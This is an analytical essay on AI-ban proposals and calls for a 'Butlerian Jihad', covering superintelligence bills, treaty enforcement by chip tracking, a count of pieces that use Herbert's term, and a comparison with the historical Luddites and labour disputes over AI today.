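The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

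Under the statement's second condition, proof of safety would not be enough to lift the prohibition, because the public could still refuse a safe superintelligence for any reason, including Hoel's dislike of machines that outdo people. No government has made the prohibition law, and the statement doesn't specify who would enforce it or how to determine whether scientists and the public had agreed.

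Sanders quoted the statement in the findings of his first bill of 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on 25 March. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the bill was meant to buy time for federal rules. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress expressly lifted the moratorium and passed laws to require federal approval of AI products, share the gains from AI with workers, and protect electricity customers, the climate and local communities. The Department of Energy could inspect for compliance.

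The bill wouldn't stop anyone from training a superintelligence in existing data centres, but it would ban exports of AI chips to data centres in countries without comparable laws. Yudkowsky says he told the people behind a proposed national ban on data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad, and that they later added a provision like this one. He doesn't name the bill, but his description fits this one. The U.S. Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

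Sanders's second bill, with Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors published the bill on 23 September. It combines two of the demands that this debate often confuses:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence;
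- a temporary pause on other advanced AI, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules.

People who broke either could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors say they are holding Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises to halt or delay work that outpaced their safeguards.

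Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence so broadly that its permanent ban, read literally, could cover more than its sponsors seem to intend. The definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. By December 2026 that arguably described products already on sale, which match skilled people at many kinds of programming and mathematics. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

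Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Congress had passed neither of Sanders's bills by early December.

Local opposition to data centres has had more success. In a Gallup poll of March 2026, 70 percent of Americans opposed a new AI data centre in their neighbourhood, and opponents held 142 protests in 42 states in July. That month New York's governor paused some state permits for the largest new ones. Some residents dislike AI itself, but most opponents object to electricity bills, water use and noise, and would have much the same complaints about a cryptocurrency mine. "Butlerian Jihad" is therefore a poor name for these local disputes. Moving a data centre to the next county would satisfy most of these opponents, but Yudkowsky would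 say it changed nothing that matters.

### Where the label fits

The label is most justified when it refers to means. James Poulos, in his essay against the Jihad, counts air strikes on data centres among "jihad-like options". Yudkowsky would shut down an entire class of machine worldwide and risk nuclear war to keep it shut down, which is at least as drastic as anything in Herbert's glossary. But Herbert's rebels destroyed the machines before their revolt produced the commandment, whereas Yudkowsky wants governments to start with a treaty. They would bomb only those who defied it, so there would be no bombing if the treaty worked as he hopes.

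The label "Butlerian Jihad" is most misleading about how long a ban would last. Herbert's commandment makes no exception for machines shown to be safe. PauseAI, the signatories of the 2025 statement and, less explicitly, Yudkowsky all want a halt that could end once people know how to build the machines safely. The title of MIRI's fuller version of the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), implies that there could be a right time to create it.

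The reasons also differ from Dune's. The commandment forbids a machine "in the likeness of a human mind", but Yudkowsky fears a superintelligence largely because it would be so unlike us. He compares it to an alien civilisation and says the danger doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. The commandment would forbid a harmless robot with an ordinary human mind but might allow an inhuman system that could wipe out humanity.

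The Sanders and Casar bill is the closest match to the Butlerian Jihad, though probably by accident. It would permanently ban machines defined by comparison with human cognition, and it would create a department to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". But its sponsors base their case on danger and corporate power, and Congress could repeal the ban at any time.

### What it would take to enforce a ban

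Enforcement would begin with chips, because training the most powerful models takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments would first have to find the existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15 percent to specific data centres. The untraced 4.5 million would be enough for about 280,000 clusters of 16. Governments could find more by demanding sales records. If they also monitored every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to search only once.

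Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It describes the most demanding kind of audit, meant to catch active deception, as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one, and in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on MIRI's research, Scher (2025) acknowledges that telling harmless work from dangerous work is difficult. The draft treaty would require the operator to switch the chips off if inspectors can't tell the difference.

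A better algorithm would let a small cluster do what once took a large one, so counting chips isn't enough and the draft treaty also restricts research. Each country would have to stop its researchers from publishing or teaching banned methods, and inspectors might interview former AI researchers and track where they live and work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, and treats covert projects separately from laboratories that governments already know about. These restrictions would be a serious loss of freedom even for people who never wanted to build a superintelligence, and campaigners should say so as frankly as Yudkowsky talks about air strikes.

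None of this would last unless the United States and China both took part. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that they and the other countries able to make advanced chips negotiate first, then deny the chips to anyone who stays out. In September 2026, in the week of President Xi's state visit to Washington, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His position makes a treaty very unlikely for now. Sanders's data centre bill records that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. If they meant it, an international agreement would remove one of the main reasons American companies are racing.

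The main objection is that someone would cheat. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would contain about 0.05 percent of the world's frontier chips. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months, which is a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. It would need over 10 megawatts of power and a lot of cooling equipment, so satellites might spot it, but smaller or well-hidden sites would be much harder to find. A country that cheated could then build the technology that honest countries had given up. De Vries made this point about North Korea in 2021, and some in the industry now make it against a US-only pause.

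Yudkowsky replies that the United States and the Soviet Union hated each other but still worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because neither government wanted a nuclear war. He thinks leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would police it for the same reason, and would gain nothing by cheating because a superintelligence would kill its owners too. If North Korea, for example, built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have the great powers destroy the data centre with conventional weapons.

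The nuclear precedent only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb, according to the draft treaty's own notes. The world has survived those failures, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it wouldn't survive a single failure to prevent it. His argument about motives also fails for a government that believes it could control the machine, and such a government is the most likely to cheat.

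In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers argued over the air strikes. One, who was frightened of advanced AI but put the chance of doom below 20 percent, called bombing Chinese data centres "suicidal". Others cited Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Another reader pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wants China in the treaty, so a strike on China would mean his plan had already largely failed.

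The case for striking a data centre also depends on how likely it is to produce superintelligence. Suppose an attack carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that killed 4 billion people, or 200 million expected deaths. Someone certain that superintelligence would kill all 8 billion people should still favour the attack if the data centre had more than a 2.5 percent chance of producing it. For someone who thought superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the threshold would be 12.5 percent. Governments would rarely have good enough intelligence to tell whether a data centre exceeded such a threshold, and they have gone to war before over weapons that did not exist.

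A pause would also become harder to enforce over time. PauseAI expects better chips and algorithms to make training so cheap that someone could eventually build a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It suggests limiting the publication of new algorithms and the improvement of ordinary hardware before that happens. If the safety problem took ten years to solve, inspectors might need to monitor little more than large data centres, but if it took a century, governments might have to restrict computers in general, as Herbert's empire did.

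## How far the call has spread since 2021

Opposition to AI seems to have grown a great deal while calls for a Butlerian Jihad have stayed rare, since people can oppose AI without invoking Herbert, as Yudkowsky, PauseAI and Sanders all have. Of 31 pieces that apply Herbert's revolt to real AI, only two explicitly call for such a revolt, and the later one dates from 2023. Most of the others mention the revolt in passing or argue against it.

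Seven English-language phrase searches, four of the web and three of recent news, turned up most of the 31, and the rest were already familiar from the debate. They fall into four types:

- a call asks people to ban, destroy or refuse AI, and uses Herbert's revolt as the model;
- a qualified call limits the idea to certain machines, or sympathises with an uprising without asking for one;
- an argument against rejects the idea;
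- a mention does none of these.

### Two forerunners

The fantasy novelist Ricardo Pinto took up the phrase in *do we need a Butlerian Jihad?*, a post he wrote in March 2015 and published that October. As a child he had thought the revolt in *Dune* was merely Luddite, but he changed his mind after reading how well computers had learned to recognise what is in a photograph.

Pinto makes his best argument in a reply to a reader. He says the weak have always had one hold over the powerful, who need what human minds can do. If machines can do it instead, "this battle could be for ever lost". When another reader says the word "jihad" makes him think of zealots with guns, Pinto answers that he opposes only technology that might replace people altogether, so his call is a qualified one.

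The post anticipates much of the later debate, including Hoel's dismay at machines that write books and the argument that a species with millions of years ahead of it has no reason to hurry. Pinto's forecast about unemployment was less accurate. He had read that automation could push it well above its Great Depression level within ten years, but eleven years later the American rate is 4 percent.

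Piotr Machura, a philosopher at the University of Silesia in Poland, gives the phrase almost the opposite meaning in *Maszyny, cnoty i „dżihad butleriański”* ("Machines, Virtues and the 'Butlerian Jihad'", 2018). He points out that Arabic has a separate word for armed struggle, and takes "jihad" in its sense of spiritual effort. He concludes that a Butlerian Jihad would mean working on oneself in order to live well among machines without rejecting them. He would ask whose good any new device serves and what it does to its user's character. He also faults two radical opponents of industrial society, Theodore Kaczynski and John Zerzan, for having no answer to the harm that going back to nature would do to people.

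This advice is sensible but a poor reading of Herbert, whose rebels destroyed the computers. A count based on titles would probably still include Machura among the opponents of AI.

### Pieces that a word search would misread

*The Gods of Logic*, a 2024 essay in Harper's Magazine by the Chilean novelist Benjamín Labatut, opens with "We will never know how many died during the Butlerian Jihad" and ends with the jihad's commandment. Anyone counting calls for a jihad by searching for either line would include the essay.

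The text in between is mostly a history of ideas. Labatut goes from George Boole, who tried to prove by algebra that absolute evil does not exist, to Boole's great-great-grandson Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about the neural networks he had championed. Labatut thinks superintelligence may be impossible, but he says that AI "is here already" and that its limits "remain decisions to be made". He wants to stop AI from giving more power to the few who can build it, and he asks readers to consider the commandment as a warning. He proposes no ban and names no machine that people should give up, though a stricter reader could count his position as a qualified call.

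The other, plainer example is *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (2026), a column on the Philippine site Inquirer.net. It retells the revolt, compares today's technology companies with its villains, and quotes Sam Altman's vision of selling intelligence "on a meter". The columnist won't rule out a jihad against Big Tech this century, but also writes that "there is no question that we ought to develop" AI for everyone's benefit, and hopes it will find a cure for cancer. Both pieces count as mentions.

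Some writers use Herbert to argue against restricting AI. The technology site Verdict says a total ban "would prove pointless" because the technology would resurface, and cites peoples in *Dune* who build machines that come close to breaking the ban. This is weak evidence because the ban in the same novels mostly held for ten thousand years. *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) opens with the Reverend Mother's line about "other men with machines", but Duncan, a software engineer, worries about cheap AI-powered hacking and about companies that use fear of superintelligence to shut out everyone else. In Duncan's view, a restriction on AI could itself put people under the control of other men with machines.

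Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, says AI doomers borrowed their script from Herbert, and recommends Isaac Asimov's story of patience through a crisis instead. The main campaigns for a halt show little sign of this borrowing, and base their case on the risk of extinction and on corporate power.

Other mentions are lighter still. In *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, a slide on AI's dangers, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft asks "How to combat?" and links to a fan wiki's page on the Jihad, then suggests that perhaps some research would do instead. *Do We Need A Butlerian Jihad?*, a blog post sceptical of AI hype, has an AI-generated illustration.

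### The count by year

The one outright call from 2023 is *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.*, published in the American political magazine Compact. It warns that people embraced social media uncritically, are only now reckoning with the damage, and should expect AI to reach further. The other new sources mention the Jihad without calling for one. A blog at Johns Hopkins Medicine urges caution about AI. Thomas, in *AI is coming for artists*, says he had always dismissed the Jihad as fanciful. Curcio, in *The Bullshit Machine*, thinks chatbots could become "fertile ground" for one. The Mary Sue, a pop culture site, calls the Jihad's commandment "increasingly logical".

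| Year | Calls | Qualified calls | Arguments against | Mentions only | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0 | 1: Pinto (October) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1: Machura | 1 |
| 2021 | 1: Hoel (June) | 0 | 1: De Vries (July) | 0 | 2 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1: Compact | 0 | 0 | 1: Plough (November) | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2: Ali; Settecase (July) | 1: McDonald | 3: Johns Hopkins Medicine (March); Thomas; Harper’s Magazine (July) | 6 |
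| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1: Ali (June) | 1 |
| 2026 | 0 | 1: Bowling (spring) | 4: Mullally (early in the year); McBryde (May); Pethokoukis (October); Duncan (October) | 4: *Dune’s Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (June); Weinberg (September); *Pope Declares Butlerian Jihad* (October); Crowcroft | 9 |
| Undated | 0 | 2: *Dispatch from the Trenches of the Butlerian Jihad*; Idiomdrottning | 2: Poulos; Verdict | 5: Young; Popular Science; The Mary Sue; Curcio; *Do We Need A Butlerian Jihad?* | 9 |
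| Total | 2 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 31 |

The yearly total rose from two in 2021 to nine in 2026, but calls of both kinds never exceeded two a year. The growth came from mentions and from arguments against a jihad. In 2026, four writers argued against one. Only Bowling came close to supporting it, and he was predicting an uprising more than calling for one.

Even the growth in the total is doubtful. Three of the seven searches covered recent news only, which favours 2026, and old blog posts disappear. The single entry for 2025 means little, because several of the undated pieces could belong there. Some entries also aren't independent. The Mary Sue and the Inquirer columnist both describe a post on X praising Herbert and a reply asking the chatbot Grok to explain it, apparently the same exchange. (Reprints don't count, so (Roughly) Daily's *We ceased to be the lunatic fringe. We’re now the lunatic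 core* (2024), which consists largely of extracts from Labatut, adds nothing to the total.)

The searches also missed a lot. They were in English and mostly skipped social media, where the jokes about Pope Leo spread. They also can't find people who want the same thing under another name. For example, Against Professional Philosophy's *Hinton & Me* (2023) is subtitled "Don't Pause Giant AI Experiments, Ban Them", which is as blunt as anything in the table, and opens with an 1812 picture of the leader of the Luddites.

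The biggest problem is the lack of a denominator. A rise from two to nine is a 4.5-fold increase, but if writing about AI in general grew by more than that between 2021 and 2026, the phrase became rarer as a share of it. A good measure would be the proportion of news articles on AI that use the phrase, excluding coverage of the Dune films. Search figures would be less useful, because Google Trends scores are relative to a term's own peak and don't separate searches prompted by worry about AI from those prompted by the films.

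### Films, ChatGPT and the news

Denis Villeneuve's *Dune* films are a serious alternative explanation for the call's spread. The first opened in the United States in October 2021, the second in March 2024, and the third is due on 18 December 2026.

The first Dune film had no visible effect on the list. Hoel wrote nearly four months before it opened, and the list has nothing from the fourteen months afterwards. The film may have done little to promote the idea, since it left out the Jihad, an omission Young regrets. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and two pieces with known dates appeared the next year.

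The second film fits the timing better. Five of the six pieces from 2024 seem to date from between March and July, and the Johns Hopkins post mentions the film. But McDonald was answering Hoel's essay in The New York Times, and Thomas's article carries a still from a new iPad advert. Judging by the dates, I think the films remind people of the phrase, and news about AI gives them a reason to use it.

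The same mixture shows up in 2026. McBryde was responding to the April attack and the papal encyclical, while Bowling had the attack and a *Dune* prequel in mind. The teaser for the third film prompted the Inquirer column. Mullally's essay came out before all of these events. On 4 December, the film site Looper published *Mentats Explained* (Pak, 2026), about why *Dune* has no computers. That article isn't in the table because it concerns the fiction. Many more like it will probably appear around the premiere, and anyone who counts uses of the phrase in January will have to exclude them.

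### Anti-AI feeling and what polls measure

The evidence that people have turned against AI is stronger than the evidence that they have adopted Herbert's term "Butlerian Jihad". The introduction to Lamont's *Robot Wars* (The Guardian Weekly, 2024) describes a "growing band of neo-luddite experts". Slashdot's *Has an AI Backlash Begun?* summarises a June 2025 Wired article that reported that the backlash "keeps growing strong". These are journalists' impressions, but a long-running poll partly supports them.

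The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022, 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and 50 percent in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Concern rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT appeared and then levelled off, with no visible effect from the second *Dune* film.

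Questions about policy get larger majorities. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. But someone who wants rules for data security expects there to be AI systems for them to cover, and could consistently use a chatbot every day.

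A poll by the Future of Life Institute comes closer to Herbert's commandment. The institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never accept it. Only the second group shares the commandment's refusal to make exceptions, and even they were answering about superhuman systems, so they may be happy to keep the machines they have.

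Elections have the same ambiguity. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) endorses Politico's description of the people who united against AI companies and their data centres in the November midterms as "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates". A parent in that coalition might be satisfied with an age limit on chatbots, which would not address another member's fear of human extinction.

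Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, see a similar problem in protest slogans. They argue that "AI" has no coherent referent, and that protesting against it as a single agent inadvertently reinforces the companies' hype and power. The claim about hype and power needs more support, since vague slogans can still help to stop a particular data centre. But the lack of a coherent referent is a good reason not to count every angry post as support for a ban. To find out how many people want a Butlerian Jihad, a pollster would have to ask whether the law should forbid thinking machines even if they were safe, and whether people would give up the ones they already use.

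## How these calls differ from labour Luddism

A worker who loses pay because of AI could answer no to both of those questions. She objects to how her employer uses the machine, and a better contract might resolve her complaint. For two centuries people have called such complaints Luddite, mostly as an insult, but several writers on AI now use the name with pride. These writers often oppose the same products as the people who call for a Butlerian Jihad, but their reasons lead to different laws.

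### The Luddites of 1811 to 1817

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North, most of them skilled, who broke machines between March 1811 and April 1817. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly flattened a knitting frame with a hammer when his master told him to adjust it. In their letters, they called him a general and later a king. Binfield (2004), who edited those letters, doubts that machines were the workers' main problem. War had closed foreign markets, and food prices were rising while wages fell, but machines were the target the workers could reach.

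The Nottinghamshire knitters used frames themselves, and the basic design was more than 200 years old. Most rented their frames from merchants called hosiers and earned a fixed price per piece. A proper stocking came off the frame as a tube. A wider frame made flat cloth, which hosiers had begun to cut and sew into cheap stockings. Knitters had long used wide frames for pantaloons without dispute, as Randall explains in *Engines of Mischief* (2006). They objected when hosiers used wide frames for stockings, because the work took little skill and the results gave the trade a bad name. They also objected to "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

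Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold began by removing the jack-wires from wide frames, which stopped the frames working but did no lasting damage. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they left the wires in local churches, to be returned when the hosiers agreed to fair prices, trained workers, payment in cash and no more cut-up stockings. The hosiers refused, and on 11 March a crowd smashed 50 or 60 frames. That November, men attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. One of them died in the gunfire, but the rest forced their way in and broke all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone.

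A letter to another hosier demanded work that was "full fashion full price and proper size", and included a drawing of a gallows. When some firms raised their prices, the workers thanked them in public and listed their names. Randall takes this to mean those firms' property was now safe. But other hosiers ignored the agreements, and the attacks resumed.

The Luddites did not always choose their targets so carefully. Some later broke ordinary frames because the knitters using them were working for low pay, or because they were women. A reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* describes masked men who beat a knitter at Lenton and broke five frames, all of them worked for full pay. The poster isn't conclusive, because its writer wanted informers and had a motive to make the attackers look indiscriminate.

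In Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, Binfield says the Luddites "were totally fine with machines" and cared only about good products, apprenticeship and decent wages. That is a fair description of Nottinghamshire but not of Yorkshire, where croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming it with hand shears that weighed 40 or 50 pounds. A shearing frame did the job with much less skill, and Randall says it would have destroyed their trade entirely, a threat that no list of fair prices could remove. One Yorkshire owner received a letter ordering him to pull down his "detestable Shearing Frames" or lose his buildings. A Stockport manufacturer received one giving him seven days to remove his machines and threatening to destroy such machines and steam looms "Let Who Will be the Owners".

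Like Hoel, the men who wrote those letters wanted the machines gone, but they objected because the machines were taking their living. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson mentions earlier proposals for a tax of sixpence a yard on machine-dressed cloth, to support displaced men while they looked for work. Such a tax would not answer someone who objects to a machine as an abomination.

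The knitters also petitioned Parliament for a bill to regulate their trade. They collected more than 10,000 signatures within days, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July 1812. Parliament had already made frame-breaking a capital crime, over Lord Byron's objections, where the maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation. Randall cites an estimate that the government had perhaps 35,000 soldiers available against the disorders, and describes a network of spies and the probable torture of suspects.

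In Yorkshire, two Luddites died in a failed attack on a fortified mill in April 1812. George Mellor and others then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, and the state hanged Mellor the following January. The last major attack, at a Loughborough lace factory in 1816, followed a one-third wage cut. *The Pentrich Rising* records more than fifty broken frames and seven executions. Binfield attributes the movement's end to soldiers and spies, the return of foreign trade, cheaper food, and some concessions on wages and machines.

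### Today's labour Luddites

The best-known modern defender of the Luddites is Brian Merchant, the technology journalist who wrote *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a sympathetic history of the revolt. The podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) discusses his view that AI belongs to a centuries-old power struggle in which bosses use new technology to deskill workers and make their jobs less secure. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Hayes takes hope from Merchant's reporting, reasoning that if the boom is a "brittle" project that certain companies are pushing, people can obstruct it without having to defeat technology itself.

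In *Blood in the datacenter*, Goedecke groups Merchant with Gavin Mueller, a media scholar, as leading critics of AI whose books more or less take the Luddites' side. Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) is a Marxist argument aimed partly at other Marxists, many of whom expected workers to inherit the capitalists' machines and put them to better use. Mueller replies that employers often chose those machines because they weakened workers' control over the job, so a change of owner may not fix the problem. He wants workers to slow technological change, and thinks resisting machines together helps them organise.

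James Sweeting of the University of Plymouth is friendlier to the technology. In *Digital Resistance Against the Lasting Manipulation of Capitalism* (2025), he argues that generative AI can be a useful tool and that capitalists, not robots, make jobs redundant. He thinks AI cannot be "ignored or prevented", so workers should control how employers introduce it. He suggests protests, boycotts and online actions such as flooding a company's website with traffic until it fails. He considers flooding a website non-violent, though it is a crime in Britain and the United States.

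Sweeting's history is too generous to the Luddites. He says they accepted that change was coming and fought over its pace, which is hard to reconcile with a seven-day ultimatum. He also says they won meaningful political and economic victories. They did win some temporary pay rises and delay some machines, but the knitters' bill failed, and Lancashire's weavers got no concession on power looms.

He also wrote that AI still couldn't do the work of the people it displaced. That is now out of date for much programming, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim. The wide frame made worse stockings than skilled knitters did, yet it still drove down their pay.

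### What unions have asked for and won

The strike by the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA against video game companies is a good modern example of labour Luddism. It began in July 2024 and lasted nearly eleven months. Performers feared that companies would use recordings of their voices and movements to generate new performances without them. The union wanted consent and pay for everyone a company might copy, including movement performers whom no player would recognise.

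Members approved a contract in July 2025 that requires companies to disclose their use of digital replicas and get the performer's consent. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike to stop companies from using replicas of their voices in new material. Pay rose by about 15 percent at once, with three further rises of 3 percent to come. The contract sets terms for using replicas but does not ban them.

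Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts asked for something closer to a ban. Their union's president demanded a 77 percent rise and a contract that would keep out both automated and semi-automated equipment. After a three-day strike in October 2024 and months of further talks, members ratified a contract in February 2025. It raised pay by 62 percent over six years and kept out full automation, but allowed some semi-automated equipment with protections for jobs. Watters, in *Luddites Win*, repeats Merchant's verdict that the strikers "were Luddites. And they won". They won handsomely on pay and only partly on machines. (The dispute was also about cranes more than AI.)

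Workers don't always agree about AI, even when they judge it by their own interests. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides of the campaign against data centres. Office workers may see the centres as a threat to their jobs, while electricians get work from building them. Jacobin suggests that construction unions could use public hostility to demand safety, job protection and a share of profits from AI companies. Those demands only make sense if somebody builds the data centres, which puts the unions at odds with Sanders's moratorium.

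### Five questions

The table compares the views of the Luddites and today's labour critics with those in the other cases on what is wrong with the machine, whom it harms, what to act against, what would settle the matter and what means are acceptable.

| Case | What is wrong | Whom it harms | Target | What would settle it | Means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nottinghamshire Luddites | Hosiers use it for shoddy, underpaid work | Knitters and their trade | Wide frames and the hosiers who misuse them | Old prices, proper stockings, trained workers | Petitions, threats, machine-breaking |
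| Yorkshire Luddites | It does the croppers' work | Croppers | Shearing frames, later mill owners | Removal of the frames | Threats, machine-breaking, murder |
| Labour Luddites today | Employers use it to weaken workers | Workers | Employers and AI companies | Workers' control over its use, or slower change | Strikes, protests, boycotts, some sabotage |
| Video game performers | Companies could copy people without asking | Performers | Game companies | Consent and pay | A strike |
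| Hoel | Its existence, among other things | Humanity, and the machine if it can feel | Strong AI | A lasting ban | Law |
| Settecase, Hudson and Kingsnorth | It imitates people or replaces their effort | Students, writers and audiences | Generative AI | People stop using it | Refusal |
| Ali | It extends colonial rule | Colonised peoples | AI and the powers behind it | Not specified | Not specified |
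| Mullally | Capital decides its direction | People under that system | The economic logic behind it | A different development of technology | A political coalition |
| Young | It takes over human skills and decisions | People who lose their usefulness | Devices that replace a wanted skill | Self-restraint | Abstention |
| Pope Leo | A few owners have too much power | Workers, the poor and others | Concentrated power | Regulation and oversight | Persuasion and law |
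| Miller | It is dangerous and a false god | Humanity | Superintelligence and its makers | A worldwide end to its development | Treaties and stigma |
| Yudkowsky and PauseAI | It could kill everyone | Everyone | The most powerful systems | A halt until people can make it safe | Law; for Yudkowsky, also air strikes by states |
| Stop AI | It could kill everyone | Everyone | Advanced AI and its developers | A permanent ban | Protest, including non-violent lawbreaking |
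| Sanders and Casar | Danger and corporate power | Workers and the public | Superintelligence and other advanced AI | A ban on one, safety rules for the other | Legislation |
| Moreno-Gama | It could end the human race | Everyone | AI executives | An end to its development | Arson and attempted murder, prosecutors allege |

The table omits Bowling because he predicts an uprising more than he calls for one. Poulos and McBryde argue against a jihad, though the target of McBryde's "war on technocracy" would be close to that of the labour Luddites.

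The most revealing difference is whether the dispute can be settled. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", and bargaining can end in a deal. A Nottinghamshire hosier could save his frames by paying the old prices. An AI company has nothing comparable to offer Hoel, because he doesn't want better terms for strong AI. Yudkowsky falls between the Luddites and Hoel. He can't accept higher wages in place of safety, but he could in principle accept proof that a system was safe.

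Most of the people who have used the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" want a law or a boycott, even though "jihad" sounds far more violent than a labour dispute. The Luddites, by contrast, killed a mill owner. In April 1812 two men also shot and wounded a Nottingham hosier who had reportedly cut two women's wages and told them to complain to Ned Ludd. A proclamation in The National Archives' *Record revealed* threatens informers with death.

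Goedecke calls Luddism the obvious comparison for the firebombing of Altman's home and for the shots fired at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported data centres. The comparison fits the methods, but Moreno-Gama said he feared extinction, which was not among the Luddites' grievances against hosiers.

### Two test machines

Real AI products tend to offend several groups at once, so it helps to imagine two machines that separate the objections.

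Suppose two hundred bookkeepers jointly own a conscious, general AI that does most of their work, and they vote on how to use it. Nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut, the accounts are better than before, trainees still learn the trade, and everyone finishes work at lunchtime. Sweeting should approve, since the workers control the machine, and the Luddite knitters of Nottinghamshire would have had little to complain about. Hoel would still object to almost all of it, because his arguments about failed prototypes, slavery and the machine's existence apply just as strongly when workers own the machine.

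But the Luddite's approval depends on counting only the human workers. If the AI is conscious and has interests, it may also be a worker, one that gets no wages and cannot quit, and the bookkeepers are now its bosses. A labour critic who opposes all exploitation would have to ask what the machine is owed, and might end up agreeing with Hoel about slavery. That argument can justify rights for the machine at least as easily as a ban, and Hoel now argues against legal personhood for AI.

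The other machine is a small program that sets couriers' pay. It estimates the lowest fee each courier will accept and offers that amount. A courier who used to earn £4 for each of 30 daily deliveries now gets £3.50 and is £15 a day worse off. The program can't hold a conversation, and nobody thinks it feels anything.

This program would infuriate a Luddite as the wide frame did. Hoel's ban would exempt it because it is specialised, Settecase would allow it because it isn't generative, and PauseAI would allow it because it is narrow. Any of them might well dislike what it does to couriers, but their proposals wouldn't help. A minimum fee per delivery would solve most of the problem and leave the program running.

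A single law therefore can't easily serve both purposes, because a ban on strong AI wouldn't raise the couriers' pay and a minimum fee wouldn't help a suffering prototype.

### Where the line blurs

Herbert's Reverend Mother makes a Luddite's complaint when she says that thinking machines let "other men with machines" enslave people. In the summary of the revolt that Blaze Media printed in Poulos's essay, the machines turn their creators into "a new technocratic class", and humanity rebels against both. Merchant could accept much of this account of the problem. He would be less likely to accept the solution, since Herbert's rebels banned the machines rather than asking for a share of the profits or a seat on the board.

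Ali starts from Luddism and moves it away from the workplace. A union can bargain for a performer because her employer needs her, but a person whom an army's software marks as a target has no contract to renegotiate and can't go on strike. Ali's "fugitive" and decolonial Luddism is for people in that position, which explains why he starts with the machine-breakers but looks to a jihad. Like the Luddites, he asks who holds power, but he doesn't think better wages would settle the question.

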